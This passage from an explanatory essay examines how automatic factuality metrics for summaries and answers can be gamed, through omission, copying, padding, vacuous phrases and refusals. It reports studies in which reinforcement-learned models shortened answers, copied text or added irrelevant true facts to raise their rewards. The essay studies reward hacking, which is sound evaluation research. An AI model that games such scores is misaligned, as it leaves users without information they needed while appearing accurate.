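If accuracy declines as a text goes on, a system can also raise its precision by stopping early. In *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) examined machine-written summaries of hospital records, chemistry papers and biomedical papers, and found a correlation of −0.75 between a summary's length and its automatic faithfulness score. One part of that score, which compares sentences with the source, rose slightly up to the third sentence and then declined.

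Adams and colleagues describe this as the model's text degenerating as it gets longer, but they claim to have found only trends, not causes. The correlation could have other explanations. All three parts of the faithfulness score rise with copying, so shorter summaries would score higher if they also copied more. Later sentences may also contain harder material. For example, one chemistry abstract opens with a reasonable motivation for the research, but confuses two molecules and misreports a measurement when it lists the findings.

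Shorter summaries may also score higher because of which parts of the source they cover. Wan and colleagues found that summaries tend to be less faithful to the middle of a long source than to its beginning and end. A longer summary may need to draw on the middle, which a short one can avoid by staying with the opening.

In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied more directly how accuracy varies with position in a summary. They had four language models summarise long documents, divided each summary into five equal parts, and used an entailment model to check the atomic facts in each part. For Wikipedia articles of about 8,000 tokens, the first fifth of Llama 3.1's longer summaries scored 0.76 and the last fifth 0.61. The whole summary averaged about 0.70, so stopping after the first fifth would have raised the score to 0.76 without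 making any sentence more accurate.

Three of the four models, all fairly small, showed a decline, but Mistral did not. With sources of 7,000 tokens, its scores rose from 0.82 in the first fifth to 0.85 in the last.

Yang and colleagues also checked human-written reference summaries of news articles. Scores for these summaries dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, while scores for Llama's kept falling, which suggests that the decline is not inherent in summarising. But the references are short highlights, whereas a long summary often ends with a conclusion that draws on the whole source. Because the check compared each fact with only one part of the source at a time, it may have marked some true conclusions as unsupported.

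Experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that coming later in a response does little by itself to make text less accurate. They had GPT-4o write about a person's early life and then their career, keeping the career section at 200 words. When they lengthened the early-life section from 100 words to about 400, the career section's precision fell only from 92.5% to 92.3%. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports a related result for models that describe images. Errors appeared earlier in the description when the researchers cropped the image, or when they gave the model two sentences of description and asked for other details. In both cases the model had less left to describe, which fits the idea that errors begin when the easy material runs out.

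Like shortening the summary, summarising the source in chunks can reduce the decline. When Yang and colleagues split 7,000-token sources into chunks, had Llama summarise each one and merged the results, the last fifth scored 0.75 instead of 0.64.

### Copying the source

A system can also avoid unsupported claims by copying sentences from the source. A summary that copied only the five minor facts in the inspection report, including the weather, would have a claim precision of 1.00 and a key-fact recall of 0. Copying the entire report would also give a precision of 1.00. Copying takes little effort, and unlike omission, it lets a long summary score well.

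Ladhak and colleagues asked in 2022 whether apparent gains in faithfulness came only from copying more of the source. They proposed comparing a system with others that copy about as much, so that it gets credit only for faithfulness beyond what copying alone would produce.

Adams and colleagues found the same link between copying and faithfulness scores. They measured copying by a density score based on the squared lengths of the copied passages, so that one long passage counts for more than several short ones. Density correlated with all three faithfulness measures on all three collections, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.78. In chemistry, two models' summaries scored 0.85 and 0.83 on one of the measures, while the papers' original abstracts scored 0.76. The models' summaries had copying densities of 9.7 and 7.5, compared with 3.5 for the abstracts. Abstracts can contain information that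 the body of a paper lacks, but these models are unlikely to have understood the research better than the people who did it.

Copied text can also mislead. Suppose the inspection report reads "The lift is working. The fire exit is at the rear. It is blocked by furniture." A summary that copied only the first and last sentences would seem to mean that furniture was blocking the lift. Both sentences exactly match the source, so a check that compares sentences one at a time could give the summary full marks.

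### What else do the scores respond to?

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested whether automatic checks respond to superficial features of the text. They trained a small neural network to predict human factuality labels from simple measures such as word overlap with the source, the share of new words and the compression ratio. They compared the network with six established checks.

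The comparison used AUC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen supported summary above an unsupported one, where 50% is chance. On ordinary summaries of documents, the network reached 76%, against 79% to 87% for the established checks. On dialogue summaries it reached 64%, above SummaC's 53% but below AlignScore's 74%. The network had the advantage of training on human labels, although they came from other datasets. The result suggests that these tests don't require much more than superficial features, though it does not prove that the established checks rely on them.

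Ramprasad and Wallace edited summaries to see which changes affected the scores. When people corrected factual errors, AlignScore, GPT-4 and the specialised checker MiniCheck gave clearly higher scores, but QuestEval's average did not change. Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source to a summary with errors also raised most scores, sometimes by as much as correcting the errors did.

Diluting errors in this way raises any averaged score. If summary A copied four more trivial sentences from the inspection report, its precision would rise from 5/6 to 9/10. An all-or-nothing score would not change, because the summary would still contain the unsupported claim.

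Some text scored well without making any claim about the subject. MiniCheck gave 0.005 to a false statement that water has "structural memory", but 0.98 to the fragment "The document discusses". Adding the fragment to the false statement raised its score to 0.49. AlignScore gave 0.93 to a sentence that only said the summary followed from the document. Ramprasad and Wallace chose these examples because they were striking, but adding such phrases also raised scores on four of the six checks by about 0.10 to 0.15 on average, roughly as much as correcting the errors did.

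GPT-4 generally gave lower scores when these phrases were present, and sometimes identified them as misleading. But it could still give a higher score when a disclaimer about possible errors replaced the whole summary. Such a disclaimer contradicts nothing in the source, but it gives the building's manager no useful information.

### How accurate are current detectors?

In *FaithBench*, the best detector had a balanced accuracy of 58%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported summaries that a detector accepts and the share of unsupported ones that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. Bao and colleagues chose source texts whose summaries existing detectors disagreed about, so the result shows only that the detectors were poor at hard cases.

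People also found these cases hard. In the first round, agreement between reviewers was sometimes as low as chance. After discussion, Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.75 for summaries that were clearly consistent or clearly wrong, but it was lower when the reviewers included borderline cases. One difficulty is that some readers welcome true information that is absent from the source.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on four datasets. GPT-4o had the best average balanced accuracy, 77%, when it judged whole summaries. On *FaithBench* alone, o3-mini did best, at 69%. This is higher than the original 58% partly because Tamber and colleagues counted only the clear cases.

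Checking claims separately did not always help. GPT-4o averaged 73% on lists of claims, four points below its best result on whole summaries, though the prompts also differed. A smaller version of MiniCheck improved from 63% to 69% when it checked claims instead of whole summaries.

Tamber and colleagues then developed FaithJudge, a method that gives the judge other summaries of the same article, with errors marked by people. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on *FaithBench* rose to 84%. The judge caught 322 of 396 summaries with clear errors and wrongly rejected 27 of 203 consistent ones. The method suits a leaderboard that uses the same articles for every new model, but it can't help with a new inspection report that has no annotated summaries.

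Later results are better, but still uneven. *FaithLens* (2025) reports an average score of 86.4 for its detector across 12 datasets, compared with 76.1 for GPT-4o without examples and 82.5 with them. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested another detector on six sets of examples and reports a median AUC of 82%. On one set, asking specifically about faithfulness instead of using a general question raised the AUC from 79% to 88%. The two papers' main figures come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly.

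### Measuring support but not completeness

Factuality checks are generally meant to measure whether the source supports the statements in a summary, and a check that ignores omissions can do that well. A doctor may want to know whether she can rely on each statement in a summary before asking what it leaves out. Support is also easier to check than completeness.

A score that favours omitting doubtful claims can be useful. For example, it may discourage a system from guessing that the gas supply passed its test. Leaving out facts becomes gaming when the manager needed them and the system could have stated them reliably.

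A support score alone is not enough to decide which summary is best. Vectara's leaderboard separately reports how often models give answers of five words or fewer, which helps to identify refusals, but summary B, at 12 words, is too long to be counted. Zhao and colleagues recommend measuring coverage as well as precision, and Adams and colleagues want researchers to consider faithfulness and relevance together.

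In a study by Adams and colleagues, four of the paper's authors, all with doctorates in chemistry-related fields, reviewed 75 machine-written abstracts from three versions of one system. The version with the best automatic faithfulness scores averaged 1.9 errors per abstract, compared with 3.2 for the original version. It also ranked worst for relevance, with an average rank of 2.12 (1 is best, 3 is worst), though the original was only slightly better at 2.04. In one example, its abstract was much shorter than the others and had fewer errors, but the reviewer still ranked it last because it included so little about the contributions of the paper it summarized.

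## How do factuality benchmarks deal with short or evasive answers?

A benchmark that automatically scores thousands of texts can't rely on a human reviewer to notice when a text leaves too much out. Some benchmarks reject replies that don't answer the request, some publish refusal rates and lengths next to the score, and some include a proxy for recall in the scoring formula.

### Rejecting replies that do not answer the request

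*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,719 requests, each about a document of up to 32,000 tokens. People wrote the requests, which ask for summaries, answers or rewritten documents. Each request comes with an instruction to use only the document.

Three model judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) each decide whether a reply is accurate, and one claim that the source document doesn't support is enough to fail it. Jacovi and colleagues note that a model could therefore score well with short replies that avoid the substance of the request. To prevent this, they added an eligibility check, in which the same judges decide whether the reply answers the request. An ineligible reply counts as inaccurate, even if the document supports every word.

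One example is a request to summarise the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is true but ineligible, because it gives no reasons.

Following the eligibility prompt, a judge lists the instructions in the request, ranks them by importance, and checks whether the reply meets each one. The judge also sees a second reply as a baseline. It then rates the first reply as having no issues, minor issues or major issues. The benchmark disqualifies a reply only if all three judges find major issues.

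According to the paper, disqualification lowered scores by 1% to 5%. The average scores in its tables fell by 0.4 to 2.9 points out of 100. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell the most, from 85.8 to 82.9, and lost first place to Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, which fell from 85.6 to 83.6. The two models' scores were within the margin of error of each other both before and after disqualification, so the swap is weak evidence of which model is better. The share of replies disqualified may be larger than the drop in scores, because disqualifying a reply that the judges had already marked as inaccurate doesn't change the score.

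### How many poor answers get through?

Jacovi and colleagues tested the eligibility judges on 450 replies that already had correct labels. GPT-4o misclassified 80.7% of the "positive" replies, Gemini 74.0% and Claude 62.7%. The error table doesn't show whether "positive" means eligible or ineligible, but the figures fit a set of 150 positive and 300 negative replies, which makes one reading much more likely.

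If positive meant eligible, these would be good answers that the judges had rejected. The three judges would have accepted 19.3%, 26.0% and 37.3% of them. Even if no two judges accepted the same answer, that adds up to less than 83%, so all three would have rejected at least 17% of good answers. Scores would then have fallen much further than they did, unless the test set was very different from the benchmark. Positive therefore almost certainly means ineligible, which gives these error rates:

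| Judge | Poor answers accepted | Good answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.7% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.0% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.7% | 5.3% |
| All three must reject | at least 80.7% | at most 5.3% |

The last row follows from the rule that an answer is rejected only if all three judges reject it. Any poor answer that GPT-4o accepts will therefore pass, so at least four in five of the poor answers in the test set would have passed. Jacovi and colleagues chose the rule so that the benchmark would remain mainly a test of support and remove only the worst answers. Rejecting an answer whenever any one judge objected would have caught at least 37% of poor answers, but it would also have rejected at least 16% of good ones.

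The error rates also make the drop in scores hard to interpret. All three judges may have wrongly rejected up to 5.3% of good answers, which is more than any model's average score fell. The published figures don't rule out that many of the disqualified replies were adequate.

The judges do not see the document during this check. Jacovi and colleagues also tried a prompt that included it, but the judges then accepted even more poor answers, up to 92% in Gemini's case. Without the document, a judge can recognise a vague reply but has little way of knowing which facts are missing. Suppose the building's manager asks which problems in the inspection report she needs to fix. "The building has some problems" would probably fail the check. Summary B says only that the fire exit is blocked, which is a specific problem, and the judge cannot tell from the request that there are four more.

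Even a weak eligibility check can make evasion the worse strategy if the system is accurate enough. Suppose an inadequate reply with one claim has an 80.7% chance of passing the check, while a full reply with six claims always passes. If each claim is 98% likely to be supported, the full reply succeeds 89% of the time and the inadequate one 79%. If each claim is only 90% likely to be supported, the figures are 53% and 73%. The two strategies do equally well at about 96% accuracy per claim, so evasion works better on the documents where a model is least accurate. For a full reply of 20 claims, the accuracy needed to match evasion rises to almost 99%.

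### What the FACTS suite changed

In December 2025, FACTS Grounding became one of four benchmarks in a larger suite, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), calls the new version "extended", but according to the paper the requests are the same. The main changes are a revised prompt for checking support and two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, in place of the original three.

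The eligibility check remains, with almost the same examples. Cheng and colleagues do not report how many poor answers the new judges miss, how many replies they disqualified, or whether both judges have to reject a reply. Newer models may well be better at this task, but the paper gives no evidence either way.

Another benchmark in the suite, FACTS Multimodal, handles omissions more directly. It has roughly 1,500 questions about images. For each question, people listed relevant facts and marked the essential ones. A reply counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contains no contradictions.

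The coverage requirement changes the ranking. GPT-5 mini had the highest share of replies without contradictions, 65.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came fifth with 58.8%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7% of its replies, compared with 58.8% for GPT-5 mini. When both tests counted, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and GPT-5 mini fifth.

A list of essential facts also seems to help the judge. In a comparison with human ratings, the coverage judge rejected 83% of replies that lacked enough essential facts, assuming that "negative" in the paper's table means inadequate coverage. It also rejected 36% of adequate replies. Cheng and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, so an adequate reply had to contain more than about half of the essential facts. At that threshold, summary B would fail with one key fact out of five, but a summary that left out two of the five would pass.

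The other two benchmarks, FACTS Parametric and FACTS Search, consist of questions with short answers and count a refusal as a failure to answer correctly. They also report each model's hedging rate (the share of questions it did not attempt) and its accuracy on the questions it did attempt. GPT-5 mini did not attempt 67.6% of the Parametric questions. It correctly answered 49.6% of those it attempted, which would rank it seventh of 15 models, but only 16.0% of all the questions, which ranks it fourteenth.

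Cheng and colleagues note that each measure encourages a different strategy. To get the highest accuracy over all questions, a model should always guess, because a wrong answer lowers the score no more than a refusal does. If only its attempts are scored, it should decline whenever it is unsure. Publishing both figures shows readers which strategy a model has followed, but they still have to decide which strategy they prefer.

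### Publishing refusals and length beside the score

Vectara's leaderboard deals with short or evasive answers by reporting each model's answer rate and average summary length in words alongside its hallucination rate. Each model summarises the same articles, and Vectara's own detector, HHEM, gives every summary a score between 0 and 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

Refusals do not count towards the hallucination rate. Vectara acknowledges that a model could lower its rate by refusing difficult articles, and publishes the answer rate so readers can notice this. Refusing is not always an error, since the prompt tells models to refuse if the text is unreadable or has too little content, and a summary of such a text would probably be worse than none.

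Suppose a model hallucinates on 5% of 900 easy articles and 40% of 100 hard ones. If it summarises them all, its hallucination rate is 8.5%. If it refuses the hard ones, its hallucination rate falls to 5.0% and its answer rate to 90%. Vectara's chart of the 25 best models included only those with answer rates of at least 95%, which would exclude this one. But the model could refuse half of the hard articles and still meet the threshold, with a hallucination rate of 6.8%.

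Short summaries count as answers. The prompt limits summaries to 20% of the passage's length but sets no minimum. For the 300-word inspection report, the limit is 60 words, so A and B are both acceptable. B is more likely to avoid a hallucination, and only the average length would show that a model tends to write summaries like B.

Do models with low hallucination rates write shorter summaries? Ecosyste.ms, a site that catalogues open-source software, has a copy of the leaderboard from August 2025. The six models at the top were:

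| Model | Hallucination rate | Answer rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntGroup Finix-S1-32B | 0.6% | 99.8% | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 100.0% | 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental | 0.8% | 99.7% | 61.5 |
| o3-mini-high | 0.8% | 100.0% | 79.5 |
| Vectara Mockingbird-2-Echo | 0.9% | 100.0% | 74.0 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 1.1% | 89.5% | 73.2 |

The model with the lowest rate wrote the longest summaries of the six, so a model can get a low rate without writing unusually short summaries. These six models aren't enough to settle the question for models in general, because their rates are all near the bottom of the scale. The dataset had about 1,000 articles at the time, so the difference between the lowest rate, 0.6%, and the highest, 1.1%, is about five summaries.

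The answer rates differ more. Kimi K2 refused to summarise about a tenth of the articles. If refusals counted as failures, as ineligible replies do in FACTS Grounding, Kimi K2 would have succeeded on 88.5% of the articles, compared with 99.2% for the AntGroup model. Whether this scoring would be fair depends on how many of the refused articles could be summarised.

Vectara has since replaced the dataset with more than 7,700 articles, some of them much longer, and was still updating the leaderboard in May 2026, according to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*. In the first results on the new articles, from late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a hallucination rate of 3.3%, while the more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. Length could explain part of this difference, but if both models were equally accurate per claim and their errors were independent, Gemini 3 Pro would have to make more than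 four times as many claims per summary to produce the whole gap. Length seems unlikely to be the full explanation, although a reader would need the average summary lengths, and preferably the number of claims, to judge.

Average length can hide very short summaries of difficult articles when the summaries of easy ones are long. BLEU's brevity penalty has the same weakness. Padding also raises the average without adding facts.

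Vectara has a commercial interest in the results. It sells HHEM and a product for correcting hallucinations, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending both. One of its own models ranked fifth in the August table, which was scored with its own detector. None of this shows that the scores are biased, and Tamber and colleagues, a team that includes Vectara employees, discuss the limitations of current detectors. But the articles are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the full test. Keeping them private also prevents developers from tuning their models to them.

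### A penalty for making few claims

A benchmark can also combine precision with a measure of how much a text says, so that a short answer gets a lower score. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that most factuality checks cannot reliably calculate recall, the obvious measure, because it is so difficult to find every relevant fact for an open question. Benchmarks usually use a target number of claims instead.

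FActScore, the claim-by-claim check described earlier, includes an optional penalty of this kind. If S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, then:

- score = S ÷ T, if T > 10
- score = (S ÷ T) × e^(1 − 10/T), if T ≤ 10

This penalty uses the same formula as BLEU's brevity penalty, but it counts claims instead of words and replaces the reference length with a fixed target of ten claims. It lowers the score of summary A, which has six claims, from 0.83 to 0.43, and that of summary B, which has one, from 1.00 to about 0.0001.

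The penalty is meant to discourage omission, but it counts every claim, whether or not it is supported. Removing A's unsupported claim raises its precision to 1.00 but lowers its score to 0.37, because the penalty is stronger when only five claims remain. Adding a false claim raises the score of any text with at least one supported claim and fewer than ten claims in total.

### F1@K

SAFE and VeriScore, two claim-by-claim checks from 2024 that search the web for evidence, use a formula that avoids this problem. It gives credit for length only when the claims are supported:

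- precision = S ÷ T
- recall at K = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is greater than K
- F1@K = the harmonic mean of the two, or 0 if S is 0

K is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. With K = 10, A has a precision of 5/6 and a recall of 5/10, so its F1@10 is 0.625. B has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/10, so its F1@10 is 0.18. The empty summary C scores 0 by definition, which avoids dividing zero by zero.

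When S is no greater than K, the formula simplifies to 2S ÷ (T + K). This has the same form as ROUGE-1 F1, with K in place of the reference length, and a similar rule applies to deletions. Cutting a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is below half the current F1@K. For A, that threshold is about 31%. Removing A's unsupported claim raises the score to 0.67, as it should.

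But the same rule often rewards adding a doubtful claim. F1@K can't exceed 1, so until a text has K supported claims, adding any claim that is more likely than not to be supported raises the expected score. If a system is 60% sure that the gas supply passed its test, it can raise its expected score by telling the manager that the supply passed. Scoring by precision alone would have discouraged that guess. An evaluator could give precision more weight in the formula, but that would restore some of the advantage of saying less.

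### Who chooses K?

K is meant to be the number of facts in a good answer, but the evaluator sets it without knowing that number for each question. SAFE's designers used 64 and 178, the median and maximum number of facts in a set of model answers. VeriScore uses the median number of claims that models make for each type of question. If models all started to write less, the median would fall, and the shorter answers would earn full recall.

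The table shows how the choice of K affects the inspection summaries.

| Summary | Supported claims ÷ all claims | F1@5 | F1@10 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/6 | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.14 |
| A without its unsupported claim | 5/5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| B | 1/1 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

A scores higher than B at all three values of K, but changing K can reverse the order of other texts. If the system in the earlier example makes five claims, 4.95 are supported on average. If it makes 20, 18.3 are supported on average. With those averages in the formula, the short version scores 0.99 and the long version 0.96 at K = 5. At K = 20, the short version scores 0.40 and the long version 0.92. By picking K, an evaluator chooses how long the best answer should be, much as an organiser does by setting a word limit.

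A single K is also too high for some questions and too low for others. The source may contain only three facts about a minor subject, so no accurate answer can get full recall at K = 10. On a rich subject, an answer with 15 supported claims would have a recall of 1.5 if the formula did not cap it. True recall can never exceed 1, so the need for a cap suggests that F1@K measures something else. Once a text reaches the cap, only precision affects its score, so a system can again raise the score by cutting doubtful claims.

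### Padding the count

Recall at K counts all supported claims equally. A summary that made ten true claims about the weather and the date of the inspection would get a perfect F1@10 without mentioning any of the five key facts. SAFE discards claims that are irrelevant to the question. This would help if the manager had asked about repairs, but less if she had only asked for a summary.

Repeating a claim can also raise the scores. If A repeated its claim about the fire exit four more times in different words, its precision would rise to 0.90, just as it would if A copied four trivial sentences. Its F1@10 would rise from 0.625 to 0.90, although the manager would learn nothing new.

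Jiang and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with Core, a filter that selects which claims to count before a check such as FActScore calculates precision. An entailment model finds claims that repeat or follow from one another. Core also weights each claim by how surprising it is compared with generic statements about the subject, so "the building exists" would get almost no weight. It then selects the non-redundant set of claims with the highest total weight.

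Core would remove the four repetitions and return A's precision to 0.83. A's F1@10 would also return to 0.625 if an evaluator calculated it from the filtered claims. Core does not penalize omissions, so B's one claim would still have a precision of 1.00. It also weights claims by how hard they are to guess, not by how much the manager needs them, so the temperature on the day of the inspection could carry more weight than the state of the fire exit.

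## What do systems learn when trained on these scores?

Developers also use scores like these to train language models, usually by reinforcement learning. The model writes several outputs for each prompt, a program scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call a score used this way a reward.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now a common training algorithm, compares each output's reward with the average reward for outputs from the same prompt. Suppose a model has written summaries A and B of the inspection report, and the reward is claim precision. A scores 0.83 and B scores 1.00. B is above the average of 0.92, so the model becomes more likely to write summaries like B and less likely to write ones like A. If the reward were key-fact recall, training would favour summaries like A instead, and then any longer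 ones that also covered the fifth key fact.

### Overlap, preferences and entailment

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a news summariser to predict each word of the reference summaries, then trained it further with ROUGE-L as the reward. The further training raised its ROUGE-1 score from 38.3 to 41.2, but human ratings on a ten-point scale fell from 6.76 to 4.18 for readability and from 7.14 to 6.32 for relevance. The retrained model's summary of a story about the racing driver Jenson Button began sensibly but ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has" and "In 11 races". It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the earlier model's summary of the same story scored 41.6.

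The arithmetic of F1 may explain the fragments. At a score of 0.50, adding words raises ROUGE-1 F1 if more than a quarter of them match the reference, and names and common words can match that often without forming a sentence. ROUGE-L works similarly but only counts matches that are in order. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, nearly every summary ran to the maximum length, and many broke off abruptly. Combining the ROUGE-L reward with the original word-prediction training worked better, raising ROUGE-1 to 39.9 and readability to 7.04.

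*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) replaced ROUGE with a reward model trained on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The language model trained on the reward model's scores wrote longer summaries than before. Controlling for length reduced people's preference for its summaries over the human-written references by about 5%, but people still chose the model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length also accounted for about a third of the largest model's advantage over a version trained only to imitate references.

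Some of the extra length was probably useful. The researchers wanted summaries that would inform someone who couldn't read the post, and coverage improved more than any other rated quality. But the reward model undervalued good cuts. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Model judges often have the same bias towards length.

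With an entailment model as the reward, summaries got shorter. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used this reward:

reward = (1 − α) × ln P(the source entails the summary) − α × ln(p_new ÷ p_old)

Here p_new is the probability the model being trained gives to the summary, and p_old is the probability the original model gave to it. The second term, a KL penalty, discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour. A larger α makes the penalty stronger. The table shows results on XSum, the collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries.

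| | Original model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model finds support | 64% | 83% | 95% |
| Human raters find support | 27% | 39% | 57% |
| Average tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Share of words also in the source | 69% | 72% | 75% |
| Raters consider the content salient | 62% | 71% | 78% |

The two trained versions also differed in how randomly they chose words, so α doesn't explain all of the difference between them. With α at 0.1, summaries were 18% shorter and shared more words with the source, though they did not copy long passages. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training, almost always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail. For example, an early version of one summary reported that police had arrested two people "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy's death at a water park, and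 a later version mentioned only the arrests.

Yet the raters considered the shorter summaries more salient as well as more accurate. The references in XSum are the opening sentences of news articles, and they often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't mention. Raters found support for only 24% of the references. The original model had learned to add such details, so training removed much text that was unsupported, like the claim in summary A. On Reddit posts, where the entailment model had already found support for 94% of the original summaries, average length fell only from 27.7 to 26.6 tokens. Stiennon and colleagues' model averaged 37.1 tokens on the same posts.

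The smallest model that Roit and colleagues tested, with 220 million parameters, did game the reward. Under the same settings as the larger models, it learned to write summaries about half as long as the references. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at satisfying both parts of the reward. They also suggest that the KL penalty is more effective when the original model is larger, because a larger model gives less probability to uninformative summaries.

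### Selecting the most precise answers

Chen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to answer open questions accurately. There was no source document, so a faster version of VeriScore checked each claim against web search results. It scored each answer in under five seconds instead of two minutes, fast enough to use during training.

In one experiment, a model wrote ten answers to each training question and was then trained to imitate the most precise one. Across six benchmarks, average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5, with a drop on every benchmark.

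Chen and colleagues note that more factual answers tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements. Chance probably adds to this effect, because an answer with few claims is more likely to contain no errors. Choosing the most precise of ten answers therefore favours short ones, even if their claims are no more likely to be true.

GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the new answers to those of the original model 51.0% of the time. The new answers had a quarter fewer correct facts, but this hardly affected the judge's overall preference, perhaps because they also contained fewer errors.

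The next experiment used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. If the more precise answer in each pair is usually shorter, the model can learn to prefer short answers in general. Chen and colleagues therefore used a pair only if it met two conditions:

- the precision of the two answers differed by more than 0.1
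- the preferred answer's length was within 10% of the other's

If summary A were the rejected answer, the preferred one would have to be 54 to 66 words long, which rules out the 12-word summary B. The model could still learn to slightly prefer brevity, because the preferred answer might regularly be a few per cent shorter.

After this training, precision was 67.8% and answers contained an average of 25.7 supported claims, more than the original model's. But GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers only 37.8% of the time. Matching the lengths helped keep the answers from shrinking, but the selection rule didn't test whether claims were relevant to the question.

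### A reward with three parts

Chen and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning with GRPO. If F is the number of supported claims and T is the number of all claims, their reward for a correctly formatted answer is:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ ln(1 + F) + μW

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, but each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. In the third, W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer over the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and preference count. An incorrectly formatted answer scores −1.

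The paper reports that it added the extra terms because a reward for factuality alone can teach a model to write much shorter, less detailed answers. An answer with one correct fact has the same perfect precision as an answer with 50 correct facts and no errors, and it is far easier to produce. Rewarding detail can also go wrong. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

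The published comparison of rewards doesn't show the expected shortening, however.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
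| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With the precision reward alone, the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 while the total number of claims fell slightly, from 45.6 to 40.1, so the model had replaced many false claims with true ones. The win rate dropped because some of the facts were less relevant to the question. Adding the detail term made this worse. Precision and detail both rose, partly because the model added general statements that were true but irrelevant.

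The preference term brought the win rate back up to 54.4%, but it lowered precision by 1.6 percentage points and left each answer with one fewer supported claim. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model, so the reward they recommend gives no weight to the detail term. Its answers grew much longer early in training and then levelled off.

A bias towards long answers is unlikely to explain the judge's preferences, because the version with 38.3 supported claims had the lowest win rate in the table. However, the study has no human ratings. It also used versions of VeriScore for both training and evaluation, so some of the gain in precision may come from the model learning what VeriScore accepts.

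### Why didn't the answers shrink?

The 1 in the denominator may be part of the reason, although Chen and colleagues don't suggest this. An answer with no false claims scores 1/2, or 0.50, if it has one correct claim and 10/11, or 0.91, if it has ten. Without the 1, it would score 1.00 however many correct claims it had.

The same change reverses the ranking of the inspection summaries. A has five supported claims out of six and scores 5/7, or 0.71, while B scores 0.50 and the empty summary C scores 0. GRPO would now train the model to favor summaries like A over ones like B.

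Adding a claim raises the expected value of F ÷ (T + 1) if the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the current score. B's score is 0.50, so any claim that is more likely than not to be supported would help. With ordinary precision, B already has a perfect score, so no claim could improve it.

This effect is strong only for short answers. Going from one correct claim to ten adds 0.41 to the score, but going from 30 to 40 adds less than 0.01. The extra 1 could have kept the model from shrinking its answers to one line, but it can hardly explain the rise from 23.5 supported claims to 30.0. A more likely cause is the move towards general facts, which are easy to get right.

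Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, used a reward without the extra 1, and their models' answers did collapse. They trained the models to answer questions from passages retrieved by a search system. The reward was the number of sentences the passages supported divided by the number of sentences in the answer. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on one set of questions. An empty sentence is one that needs no evidence beyond the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column measures how often the answer contained the expected facts, so it works like recall.

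| Training | Words | Copied text | Reward | Refusals | Empty sentences | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 38.8% | 87.1% | 6.1% | 21.5% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 13.7 | 72.8% | 98.9% | 0.0% | 18.1% | 27.6% |
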